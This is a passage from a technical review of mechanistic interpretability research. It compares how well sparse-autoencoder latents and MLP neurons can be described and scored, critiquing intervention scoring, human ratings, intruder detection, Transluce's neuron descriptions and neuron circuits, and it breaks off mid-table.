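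The explainer had seen the ten tokens that each unit promotes most, so the evidence is not fully independent. The researchers tested the descriptions on roughly the next fifty tokens instead, but a description could still succeed by naming a theme that those tokens share with the top ten. The test therefore partly measures whether a unit's promoted tokens share a theme.

Leaving out the top ten tokens also penalises units with very narrow effects. One latent fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and promotes the full stop that follows. No other token stands out from the noise in its output weights. Its next fifty tokens are close to arbitrary, so even a perfect description would score about 50%. If such narrow effects are more common among latents than neurons, the test understates the latents' lead.

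As a control, Bricken and colleagues ran the test on latents from the model with shuffled weights. These latents had outscored the real ones on the activation test, but their median on this test was 50%. That result was almost guaranteed, because shuffled output weights promote arbitrary tokens whatever the latents are like.

### Intervention scoring

In a deeper model, later layers process a unit's output, so the weights alone don't show the unit's full effect. Paulo and colleagues instead changed a latent's activation while the model generated text, and measured how well the description could be inferred from the result.

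For a description z, the score is

S = E_x [ E_i log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

where x is a prompt, i is a continuation generated with the intervention, g is one generated without it, and p is the probability that the scorer assigns to the description after reading the continuation. Since surprisal is −log p, S is the average drop in the scorer's surprisal about the description. With natural logarithms, a score of 1 means that the intervention made the description about 2.7 times as probable, on (geometric) average.

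The score is only meaningful at a fixed strength, because a large enough push makes almost any direction easy to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show what this looks like. When they amplified a latent described as concerning purchases too strongly, the model wrote "purchase" over and over. Paulo and colleagues define the strength of an intervention I as

σ = E_x [ D_KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_I(· | x) ) ]

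The quantity σ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities from their normal values. The size of the push was tuned for each latent to bring σ within about 10% of a target.

They gathered 40 prompts for each latent and cut each prompt off at the first token that activated the latent. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, was given ten of these prompts, each with the tokens whose probability the intervention raised most. For scoring, the subject model continued each of the other 30 with up to eight tokens, once with the intervention and once without, and the scorer estimated how likely it was that the passage contained "an amplified amount of" whatever the description named.

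At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained latents scored higher than latents from a dictionary of random directions, especially under stronger interventions. The trained latents' own descriptions also scored higher than descriptions shuffled among them. Scores for trained latents rose in later layers, but the effects of random latents remained uninterpretable even in those layers.

Intervention scores at layer 32 had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues conclude that some latents score badly on fuzzing because they are better described by their effects than by the contexts they activate in. However, the two scores are for different descriptions of the same latent, one written from activating text and the other from the intervention's effects. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that descriptions that predict activations well tend to predict effects badly. It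 also largely disappears in the early layers, where all the intervention scores are low, and in the last layer, for reasons the paper doesn't explain.

The experiment has no neuron baseline. Its only controls are the random dictionary and the shuffled descriptions. Beating random directions is a weak test here, because neurons' output vectors are also learned and might beat them too. The result suggests that activation-based scores underrate some latents, but they could also underrate some neurons.

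### The same descriptions tested on inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested both latents and neurons, and compared three ways of writing a description. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, worked from one of the following:

- **Activating text:** the passages on which the unit fires most strongly, as in the usual pipeline.
- **Projection:** the tokens that the unit's direction promotes and suppresses most when multiplied by the unembedding.
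- **Amplification:** the tokens whose logits change most, on average over 32 random prompts, when the unit's activation is set to a high value.

They also joined the three descriptions into one. For the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four settings of the unit's activation, corresponding to KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5 in each direction. A judge then read the description and three sets of twelve continuations, one set from the unit and two from other randomly chosen units. The judge picked the set that matched the description, which guessing would get right 33% of the time.

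| Units | Activating text | Projection | Amplification | All three joined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 36.9% | 45.8% | 43.8% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP latents | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream latents | 71.8% | 64.2% | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP latents | 35.1% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream latents | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% | 66.9% |

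The 95% margins of error range from 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points. The closest match is between the neurons and the MLP latents of Llama 3.1 8B, although the neurons come from the instruction-tuned version and the latents from the base model.

With descriptions written from activating text, the latents lead by 13 points, and the neurons are barely above chance. With descriptions written from the projection, the lead is 2 points, within the margin of error. Much of the neurons' disadvantage on this test therefore comes from how the explainer described them. But latents still lead by 9 points with descriptions written from amplification, and by 11 with all three descriptions joined.

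The table also shows how much the choice of site can matter. When descriptions come from activating text, the gap between Llama's residual-stream latents and its neurons is 35 points. About 22 of those points are between the residual-stream latents and the MLP latents, leaving only 13 between the MLP latents and the neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which may make their units harder to steer. Gemma's MLP latents do no better than Llama's neurons when described from activating text.

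#### A reversed result on the input test

In the matching input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's peak activation per sentence was higher on average for the first five. Neurons did much better than Llama's latents on this test. Descriptions generated from activating text passed 85.6% of the time for neurons, 56.4% for Llama's MLP latents and 30.3% for its residual-stream latents.

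The main reason is probably the pass rule. A neuron in Llama is almost never exactly zero, so one of the two averages is nearly always higher, and a worthless description passes about half the time. A sparse latent may stay at zero in all ten sentences, which makes the averages tie. A tie counts as a failure, so a worthless description of a latent almost never passes.

Correcting the neurons' rate for guessing lowers it to 71%, which is still higher than the latents' rate. But the rule also lets a neuron pass if it tends only weakly to activate more on the first five sentences. If its peak activations are roughly normally distributed, those sentences need to raise them by an average of only two thirds of a standard deviation for it to pass 86% of the time. A latent has to fire on at least one of five invented sentences, which may require one of them to contain its exact trigger. The result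 doesn't contradict the latents' lead on detection and fuzzing, but it shows how a scoring rule can reverse the ranking of latents and neurons.

#### Agreement between causes and effects

The researchers also read and compared two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma latents, one from activating text and one from the projection. They counted only descriptions that passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of latents. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the projection gave a more general version of the same concept. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. So a latent may need a separate description of its effect even if the description of its triggers is good.

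Projection and amplification need no activating text, so they can also describe latents that appear to be dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such latents from Gemma's dictionaries and built prompts from their output-based descriptions and promoted tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents but only 9% of the MLP ones. Most of the latents that activated needed only the start-of-text marker and a single token. Such prompts hardly resemble ordinary text, so the finding is weak evidence that excluding dead latents removes much that matters in practice.

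### Swapping the activations of described neurons

Amplification sets a unit's activation to a level chosen for its effect, so a unit could pass such a test even if it has little influence at its normal activations. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons by swapping activations between prompts, so they used only activations that the neurons reach normally.

Suppose a neuron's description mentions years. The researchers give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with its value from the prompt "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year the model uses, the model should now answer 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes as expected.

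They mostly swapped neurons in groups, since MLP layers spread concepts over many neurons. They chose a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that together cover 27% of all the descriptions. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by the score of the matching description and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. They compared the results with those from a random ranking and from a ranking that put first the neurons most active on tokens for the concept and least active on other tokens.

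Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen ones on most tasks. The exception was number neurons, which did better than random ones but far worse than those chosen by activation. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked by activation accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

The activations therefore contain useful information about which neurons matter, but the descriptions and their scores lose most of it. This counts against the descriptions more than against neurons. But Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, and they doubt that individual neurons are the right unit of analysis. They didn't test latents, and a single latent might fail for the same reason if the model spreads a concept such as "year" over many of them.

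### Concentrated effects

A description of an effect is easier to write if the effect is confined to a few tokens. Gao and colleagues measured how concentrated effects are, without writing any descriptions. They trained dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, removed one active latent at a time, and recorded the change in every token's logit over 16 positions, beginning with the one where they removed it. They subtracted the median change at each position, since raising every logit equally has no effect on the probabilities. If δ is the list of all the remaining changes and N is its length, the measure is

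(Σ |δ_j|)² / (N · Σ δ_j²)

This measure equals n/N when n entries change by the same amount and the rest don't change, so one can read it as the effective share of tokens affected. It doesn't depend on the size of the effect. For normally distributed changes, which one would expect from a random direction, it is 2/π, or about 64%.

Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of GPT-2's vocabulary at each position, while removing a residual-stream dimension affected the equivalent of 60%. The dimensions' effects are thus only slightly more concentrated than those of random directions, which fits the earlier evidence that the dimensions are barely privileged. The latents' effects are much more concentrated, but still spread over the equivalent of 5,000 to 7,000 tokens. Effects were more concentrated in dictionaries that allowed more latents to be active at once, until the trend reversed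 at 512 active latents, close to the stream's 768 dimensions.

This measures the sparsity of effects, not the quality of explanations. A latent that promotes every French word would score worse than one that promotes ten unrelated tokens, even though the French latent is far easier to describe. The experiment also includes no MLP neurons, so its large gap is over a weak baseline.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) checked whether the ten tokens that each latent promotes most belong together. To pass, a latent needed tokens with similar spellings and similar embeddings, and a concentrated effect. One latent that passed promotes words such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Averaged across layers, 24% of latents passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. The researchers set the threshold for each of the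 three criteria at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's latents could pass.

Latents that pass do affect the output, however. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng removed latents that had passed and measured the change in the logit of the token each one promotes most. They compared each with a latent that had failed but fired at the same position, and they matched the size of the two interventions. Removing the latent that had passed had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

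In Llama, almost no latents pass in the early layers, but more than half do in the last. Liu and Deng found the opposite pattern when they looked instead for coherent tokens that activate a latent. Many latents passed in the early layers and almost none did after the first third of the model. If other models behave similarly, activation-based scores will tend to underrate latents in late layers. Cunningham and colleagues suggested this as one reason why scores decline with depth on Pythia-70M.

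Liu and Deng didn't run their test on neurons, but they note that in earlier work, descriptions of neurons based on next tokens generally fell short of the baseline. They consider this consistent with polysemanticity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that for Llama's neurons, descriptions from the projection scored 14 points lower on the input test than descriptions from activating text, but 9 points higher on the output test.

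## Human ratings and tests without a written explanation

A low automated score can come from a poor description or from a confusing unit. To separate the two, researchers have asked people to judge units directly, built explanations with a fixed procedure instead of a language model, and tested units with no explanation at all. Anthropic's human ratings show a very large gap between latents and neurons. Most of the other work compares latents only with other latents, so it is more useful for evaluating the tests than for learning about neurons.

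### Anthropic's blinded ratings

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any of their metrics. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated latents and neurons from their one-layer model without knowing which were which. As in the automated test, the examples covered each unit's whole range of activation, which was divided here into 11 intervals. He scored 412 intervals from 162 units, about two and a half per unit.

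Jermyn first formed an interpretation of the unit from its activating text in all the intervals and from the tokens it promotes most. He then gave points as follows:

| What the rubric rewards | Points |
|---|---:|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Activating tokens that fit the interpretation | 0–5 |
| Promoted tokens that fit the interpretation | 0–3 |
| A clear difference in strength between promoted tokens that fit and those that don't | 0 or 1 |
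| A specific interpretation | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15 because the fourth row's single point is available only when some promoted tokens don't fit, which rules out full marks in the third row.

The median score was 12 for latent intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the unit. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective.

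The rubric's points for output effects did not create the gap between latents and neurons, although latents also did better on Anthropic's automated test of promoted tokens. The two rows for output effects contribute at most 3 points together, so without them at least half of the latent intervals would still score 9 or more out of 11, and the median neuron would still score 0. Seeing the promoted tokens could still have helped Jermyn find an interpretation.

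The bigger weakness is that one person, who had also helped write the rubric, gave all the ratings. The blinding may have been imperfect too, since neurons fire on far more of the surrounding text than latents do, and someone who had spent months looking at latents might notice. The rubric also penalizes failing to find a hypothesis very heavily, because every row depends on having one. A neuron with four clear but unrelated triggers could get 0 from one rater and several points from another who was willing to list all four. The 412 scores are not independent, since intervals from the same unit share an interpretation. These problems are unlikely to reverse the result, because the medians are near opposite ends of the scale, but the size of the gap could be quite different with other raters.

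Intervals with higher activations fit the interpretations better than those with lower ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent's direction may differ slightly from that of the feature it should represent, which would mainly make its weak activations inconsistent.

The ratings agree with Claude's scores for the same model, and with the later inspection of 50 latents and 50 neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet. So at least in the one-layer model, the neurons' low scores are not just due to Claude failing to describe what the neurons respond to.

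### Google DeepMind's ratings compare dictionaries

Google DeepMind developed new kinds of sparse autoencoder that reconstruct activations more accurately. In 2024 it ran larger studies, with more raters, to check that the latents had not become harder to interpret.

The first was the Gated SAE, which computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the standard design. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma 7B. They saw the latents in random order without knowing which dictionary each came from. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether some explanation fit each latent's behaviour, especially on the examples that activated it most strongly.

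With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than standard ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable to standard ones, but could not say that they were better.

The second design, JumpReLU, sets a latent's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. For *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues had five raters each judge one latent from each of 81 dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, for 405 ratings in total. This time the raters saw examples from the whole range of activation and decided whether the latent mostly had a single meaning. JumpReLU, Gated and TopK latents received similar ratings. If the ratings were split equally among the three designs, each had 135, enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points in the share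 of "yes" answers but not a much smaller one.

The same researchers computed simulation scores for 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries, with Gemini Flash as both explainer and scorer. JumpReLU latents had a slightly higher average score than Gated ones, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs. A randomly initialised dictionary had a much lower average, though it was still clearly above zero.

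These simulation scores are not comparable with those from other studies. Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the description, with the true values hidden. A description that just lists words from those passages could therefore score well, though it would do poorly on new passages.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) reprinted both sets of results in *Gemma Scope*, the paper that released their large public collection of dictionaries, and saw little discernible difference between the three designs. They did not run a new experiment, so this should not count as a replication.

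These studies compared dictionaries with one another and included no neurons. Without a "yes" rate for neurons from the same raters, the rate for latents is little evidence about the gap between latents and neurons. The comparisons do suggest that the gap doesn't depend much on which of these dictionary designs a study uses.

*C²R* (2026) similarly had three annotators take over the language model's role for 30 latents from two kinds of dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as the annotators 97.3% of the time, and the scores based on human and model answers had a correlation of 0.74. This supports using a model in place of human scorers, at least for latents.

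### Explanations built from token patterns

Another way to remove the language model is to replace its written explanation with token patterns that a program extracts. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, developed such a method for neurons, and Gao and colleagues used a modified version to compare dictionaries for GPT-2 small.

Gao and colleagues wanted to catch descriptions that are too broad. They cite a case from OpenAI's earlier work in which a unit fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a description that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high simulation score. Catching such errors requires checking many places where the description predicts activity, which is expensive with a language model but costs almost nothing with pattern matching. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that simulating 100,000 latents on one 4,096-token text would cost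 $12,500 to $25,000.

Suppose a unit fires on the last word of "Whatever happens, don't ever stop", and treat "don't" as one token. The method works as follows:

1. It looks for the shortest ending that keeps at least half of the original activation. Here "stop" and "ever stop" fail, but "don't ever stop" works.
2. It replaces each token in that ending with a meaningless padding token. If the unit still fires without "ever", that position becomes a wildcard, and the pattern is "don't", any token, "stop".
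3. It adds padding at the beginning to see whether the unit depends on the position in the text.
4. It repeats this for other activating passages and combines the patterns. A second passage might add "can't stop".

The patterns then predict that the unit fires in "don't you stop" but not in "bus stop". Precision is the share of predicted firings that actually occur, and recall is the share of actual firings that the patterns predict. The description "stop" would have perfect recall for this unit but poor precision. Gao and colleagues built the patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen activations of each latent and used another 16 to measure recall.

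Gao and colleagues illustrate the results with two latents. One fires in passages about pranks and puns, and its patterns have a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.56. The other fires on digits in strings such as timestamps and file codes, and its patterns have a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. These low scores may reflect the method more than the latent, because a list of exact tokens can't express a general rule about numbers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures only very simple patterns.

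TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of latents from standard ReLU dictionaries, slightly lower precision, and a higher F1 score. Latents were generally easier to capture in dictionaries with more latents and fewer active at once. Gao and colleagues did not run the method on neurons or residual-stream dimensions.

Foote and colleagues originally built patterns for every neuron in a six-layer model with an activation function designed to make neurons more interpretable. The average F1 score fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. These scores can't serve as a baseline for the GPT-2 latents because the model was different and the researchers tested only on the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, counting a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. But they show that scores for neurons can fall with depth even when no language model writes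 a description or predicts activations. Gao and colleagues found that latents were also easier to capture with token patterns in earlier layers.

#### Why a direct comparison could mislead

Even with the same model and sampling, F1 scores could favour neurons simply because neurons fire more often. Consider a useless pattern that matches every token:

| Share of tokens on which the unit fires | Precision | Recall | F1 |
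|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 46%, a neuron in the one-layer model | 0.46 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.1%, a sparse latent | 0.001 | 1 | 0.002 |

Gao and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own dictionaries. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents with 512 active on each token, the latents were easy to explain on average because many fired almost everywhere.

A neuron or latent can also have a high F1 score without having a single meaning. One neuron studied by Foote and colleagues has three separate groups of patterns, for a Dutch phrase, an English one and a Swedish one. The method lists all three, so it can predict the neuron well even though the neuron is polysemantic. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) nevertheless treats higher F1 scores as a sign of a closer one-to-one match between patterns and latents. It reports the highest scores at the largest of three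 sparsity settings and attributes the lower scores at the smallest to unrelated reasoning concepts sharing a latent. This explanation is plausible, but the F1 score alone can't establish it.

#### Reconstruction and classification

Average scores ignore how much of the model's activity the latents leave out. To account for this, Gao and colleagues also used the patterns to predict each latent's activation, rebuilt the residual stream from these predictions, and measured how well GPT-2 then predicted the next token. A pattern that misses a frequently active latent worsens the result more than one that misses a rare latent. The explanations preserved more of the model's performance than simple two-token statistics did, and results were better for larger and sparser dictionaries. The same test on neurons would show whether latents still do better when the score reflects both inaccurate explanations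 and missing activity.

Another test uses no written explanations. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the single latent whose activation best predicted the answer. The best latents did substantially better than the best residual-stream dimensions. However, GPT-2 small has only 768 such dimensions, so a dictionary with many thousands of latents has more chances to contain a good match. The result shows that recognisable concepts are easier to find somewhere in the dictionary, not that a typical latent is easier to interpret. The comparison also leaves out MLP neurons, which are a stronger baseline than residual-stream dimensions.

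### Finding the intruder

In July 2025, Paulo and Belrose proposed measuring interpretability without explanations. They count a latent as interpretable if someone who has seen text that activates it can recognise text that doesn't, even if they can't explain the difference.

In the main test, the judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder, so the judge can't identify the intruder by a lack of highlighting. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and random guessing is right 20% of the time. All four activating passages come from the same decile of the latent's activation distribution, and the score is the average accuracy across the ten deciles.

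The researchers trained four TopK dictionaries on MLP outputs in SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. Each dictionary has about 32,000 latents, 32 of them active on each token. They acted as the human judges, usually seeing 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent. The preprint covers 56 latents, and the ICLR 2026 version covers 105.

In the later version, Paulo and Belrose found the intruder 64% of the time. Accuracy was above 80% for about a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. It was 78% for passages from the highest activation deciles and fell by up to 20% towards the lowest, where it was still well above chance. The most interpretable latents stayed above 75% even in the lowest deciles, which suggests that weak activations are not just noise, at least for these latents.

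Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy. This is high given how few sets the people saw. With 15 sets and a true accuracy of 64%, the margin of error for a single latent is about 24 percentage points. Claude also tended to do worse than the people, so there is little sign that it relied on patterns too obscure for them to notice. Weaker models are less useful as judges. For example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27%, barely better than guessing.

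Human accuracy also correlated more strongly with fuzzing scores (0.77) than with detection scores (0.48). This is a reason to give more weight to the fuzzing gap in the earlier comparison on Gemma and Llama, although both correlations come from latents alone.

#### Does a latent mean the same thing at every strength?

In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile. If a latent only detected whether a single concept was present, passages with weak and strong activations would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20%.

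Llama 3.1 70B picked out the intruder 51% of the time when four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest. With four weak passages and one strong one, it was right only about 13% of the time, possibly because weak passages have less in common with one another. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents are not simple on-off detectors of one concept.

#### A cheaper test with embeddings

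Paulo and Belrose also tried to do without a large judge. Their example embedding scoring works like the earlier embedding score, but with activating passages in place of a description. For a new activating passage q, the method computes

Δ = (average similarity of q to activating passages) − (average similarity of q to other passages)

and does the reverse for a new passage that doesn't activate the latent. The score is the AUROC for these differences.

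An ordinary embedding model did poorly, probably because it didn't process the highlighting correctly. After the researchers fine-tuned one on about 300 latents from another model, the correlation between its scores and human accuracy rose from 0.42 to 0.78. They chose training latents with high fuzzing and detection scores, which may partly explain why the new scores also had a correlation of 0.87 with fuzzing scores. The method is fast enough to score whole dictionaries, but its scores are less independent of the explanation-based scores than the lack of a written explanation suggests.

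#### How neurons might do

Paulo and Belrose did not test neurons. Their later version adds dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and transcoders for Pythia-160M, but it still has no neuron baseline. But we can work out how the test would treat a polysemantic unit.

Suppose a unit has several equally common, unrelated triggers, and the judge always recognises when two passages share one. The judge picks the passage that matches none of the others, and guesses if there are several. With two triggers, there is a 50% chance that three of the four activating passages share one trigger and the fourth has the other. In that case, neither the fourth passage nor the intruder matches any other, so the judge guesses between them and is right half the time. Otherwise the judge always finds the intruder, so overall accuracy is 75%.

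| Unrelated triggers | Expected accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 46% |
| Very many | 20% |

A neuron with two clear triggers could thus score higher than the average latent in SmolLM2. The test penalises a unit heavily only if it has many triggers or if its triggers are hard to recognise. Anthropic's rubric is stricter, since a unit with several unrelated meanings may get no points at all, so the gap between latents and neurons could well be smaller on this test.

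The test also needs passages in which the unit never activates. A neuron that fires on 46% of tokens would have almost no such passages of 32 tokens, so researchers would have to ignore its weaker activations, as Paulo and colleagues did.

How often a unit fires may itself affect its intruder score. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied intruder detection to 141 latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. An earlier version of the experiment used latents that fire frequently, and almost none of them were clearly interpretable, so the researchers switched to less active ones. Results from such a different model may not carry over to language models, but they suggest that a low intruder score for neurons could partly reflect how often they fire.

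## Neurons with better descriptions or sparser activity

Neurons may score badly because their descriptions are poor, or because ordinary training leaves them firing in too many contexts. Researchers have tested the first possibility by putting more effort into each description, and the second by training networks in which few neurons fire at once.

### Choosing the best of 25 descriptions

In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each neuron has two descriptions, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones (Choi, Huang et al., 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). Separate descriptions suit Llama's gated neurons because different inputs often trigger their positive and negative activations.

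The explainer received 10 to 20 of the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, with the active tokens highlighted, and generated 25 candidate descriptions from slightly different prompts. A scorer then used each candidate to predict activations on 20 other top passages and five random ones. The candidate whose predictions correlated most strongly with the actual activations became the neuron's description.

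Candidate descriptions of the same neuron could score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The worst mentioned technical information and official documentation. The best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", a spelling pattern that is easy to miss in passages on unrelated subjects and in several languages. A pipeline that wrote only one description would probably have given this neuron a score near zero.

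To make so many predictions practical, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer. They also improved the explainer by distillation, training GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. Without this training, the explainer would need about 150 attempts to match 50 from the trained version. Extra attempts brought steadily smaller gains.

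The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1 for $1,300, less than a tenth of a cent each. The models and prices differ, but a fair comparison would require similar effort in describing neurons and latents.

#### Scores of 0.61 and 0.55

Choi and colleagues compared the automated descriptions with human ones for 100 random neurons. The human expert, one of the researchers, had consistently outscored three other people in a trial. The expert saw the same examples as the explainer and could revise each description after checking its score. On new passages, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the human ones, and scored higher for 75 of the neurons.

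This comparison slightly favours the automated method, which had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert averaged three. The scorer had also been trained on machine-written descriptions. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B model as the scorer, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's, so the scores depend heavily on which model does the scoring.

Both figures are far above the 0.15 average for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Better descriptions explain only part of the difference, because the model and the text also changed. Even when Choi and colleagues used the older prompt format, which lists every token with its activation, their scores stayed above 0.15.

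In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the scores also form two clusters that the average doesn't show, so many neurons remain hard to describe even after 25 attempts. Some of the failures may come from the explainer, but the human and automated scores were correlated across neurons, which suggests that some neurons are themselves harder to describe.

The high scores also apply mainly to strong activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their test passages don't represent a neuron's full range of activations, and they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. So their result is compatible with Anthropic's blinded ratings, in which the median neuron scored 0 across the whole range.

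#### Why 0.61 is not comparable to a fuzzing score

Transluce's 0.61 is a correlation, for which uninformative predictions score about 0, while fuzzing measures accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.5. The 0.61 is therefore not directly comparable to the median fuzzing scores for Llama 3.1 8B, which were 0.81 for residual-stream latents and 0.55 for the top 32 neurons.

Correlations cannot be reliably converted into accuracies. If a unit is simply on or off, the test contains equal numbers of active and inactive items, and the scorer errs equally often on both, the correlation is 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy. Under these assumptions, a correlation of 0.61 would correspond to an accuracy of about 0.80, almost the same as the latents' fuzzing score. But the untuned scorer's correlation of 0.38, for the same descriptions, would correspond to 0.69. Transluce's test also requires the scorer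 to predict an activation strength for every token and uses mostly top-activating passages, whereas the fuzzing test sampled equally from all ten deciles of activation.

Choi and colleagues didn't score any SAE latents. They chose neurons because the neuron descriptions were already useful and didn't require the work of training dictionaries. Their method would also work on latents and would probably raise the latents' scores, so we don't know whether better descriptions narrow the gap between neurons and latents.

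### Small circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Transluce, examines whether neurons are good units for tracing a computation. It compares circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B, where a circuit is a small set of units that together produce some behaviour. The comparison uses grammatical agreement. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

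They measured how far a circuit could reproduce the model's preference by itself:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. M is the whole model, C is the model with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average activation, and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed this way. If the correct verb leads by 4 in the whole model, by 3.8 with the circuit alone and by 0 with everything fixed, the faithfulness is 0.95. In another test, only the circuit's own units were fixed, which should destroy the preference for the correct verb if the circuit is complete.

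Circuit size depended heavily on how neurons were defined. Earlier circuit studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output as their baseline. Arora and colleagues used the MLP's hidden vector instead and needed circuits about a hundredth of the size. They then closed the remaining gap with the latents by using a less noisy estimate of each unit's contribution. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results. Neurons were also competitive with latents in tests on two Gemma 2 models.

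In another experiment, they traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the circuit's 257 neurons, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital. Huang and colleagues had found no such single neuron in GPT-2 XL, though they used different tasks and swapped activations instead of scaling them.

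The circuit results don't measure how well people or models can describe the neurons. A neuron with five unrelated triggers can belong to a small, faithful circuit if only one of those triggers occurs in the task. The results therefore don't contradict the latents' higher description scores, but they undermine the inference that, because neurons are harder to describe, researchers need a dictionary to find a compact account of what the model computes.

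Automated descriptions can also miss a neuron's role in a circuit. For one of the neurons that contributed most to verb agreement, Transluce's descriptions mention the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and direct references to objects or concepts. When Arora and colleagues looked at the examples themselves, they found that the neuron's negative activations mark plural subjects in English and its positive ones seem to mark plural verb forms in Spanish and Portuguese. Neither description mentions grammatical number, which is what the task varied.

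Shabalin and Piotrowski got more mixed results when they replaced whole MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons on each token and trained a linear correction to the result. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. In circuits that used 10 to 100 units per token, Google's transcoders did better than the neurons, while TopK transcoders did not.

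### Training a network to use few neurons

Instead of describing existing neurons better, one can train a model whose neurons fire more selectively. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built the TopK rule into the language model itself:

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Their main model has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, 32 times the width of its residual stream, and keeps K = 8 neurons per layer active on each token. So the average neuron fires on about one token in a thousand, which is typical of a sparse latent. They trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

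GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from this model and from three dense versions without the TopK rule, using each neuron's top contexts. It then used each description to classify ten active and ten inactive examples. The last column rescales its accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy (95% interval) | Rescaled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
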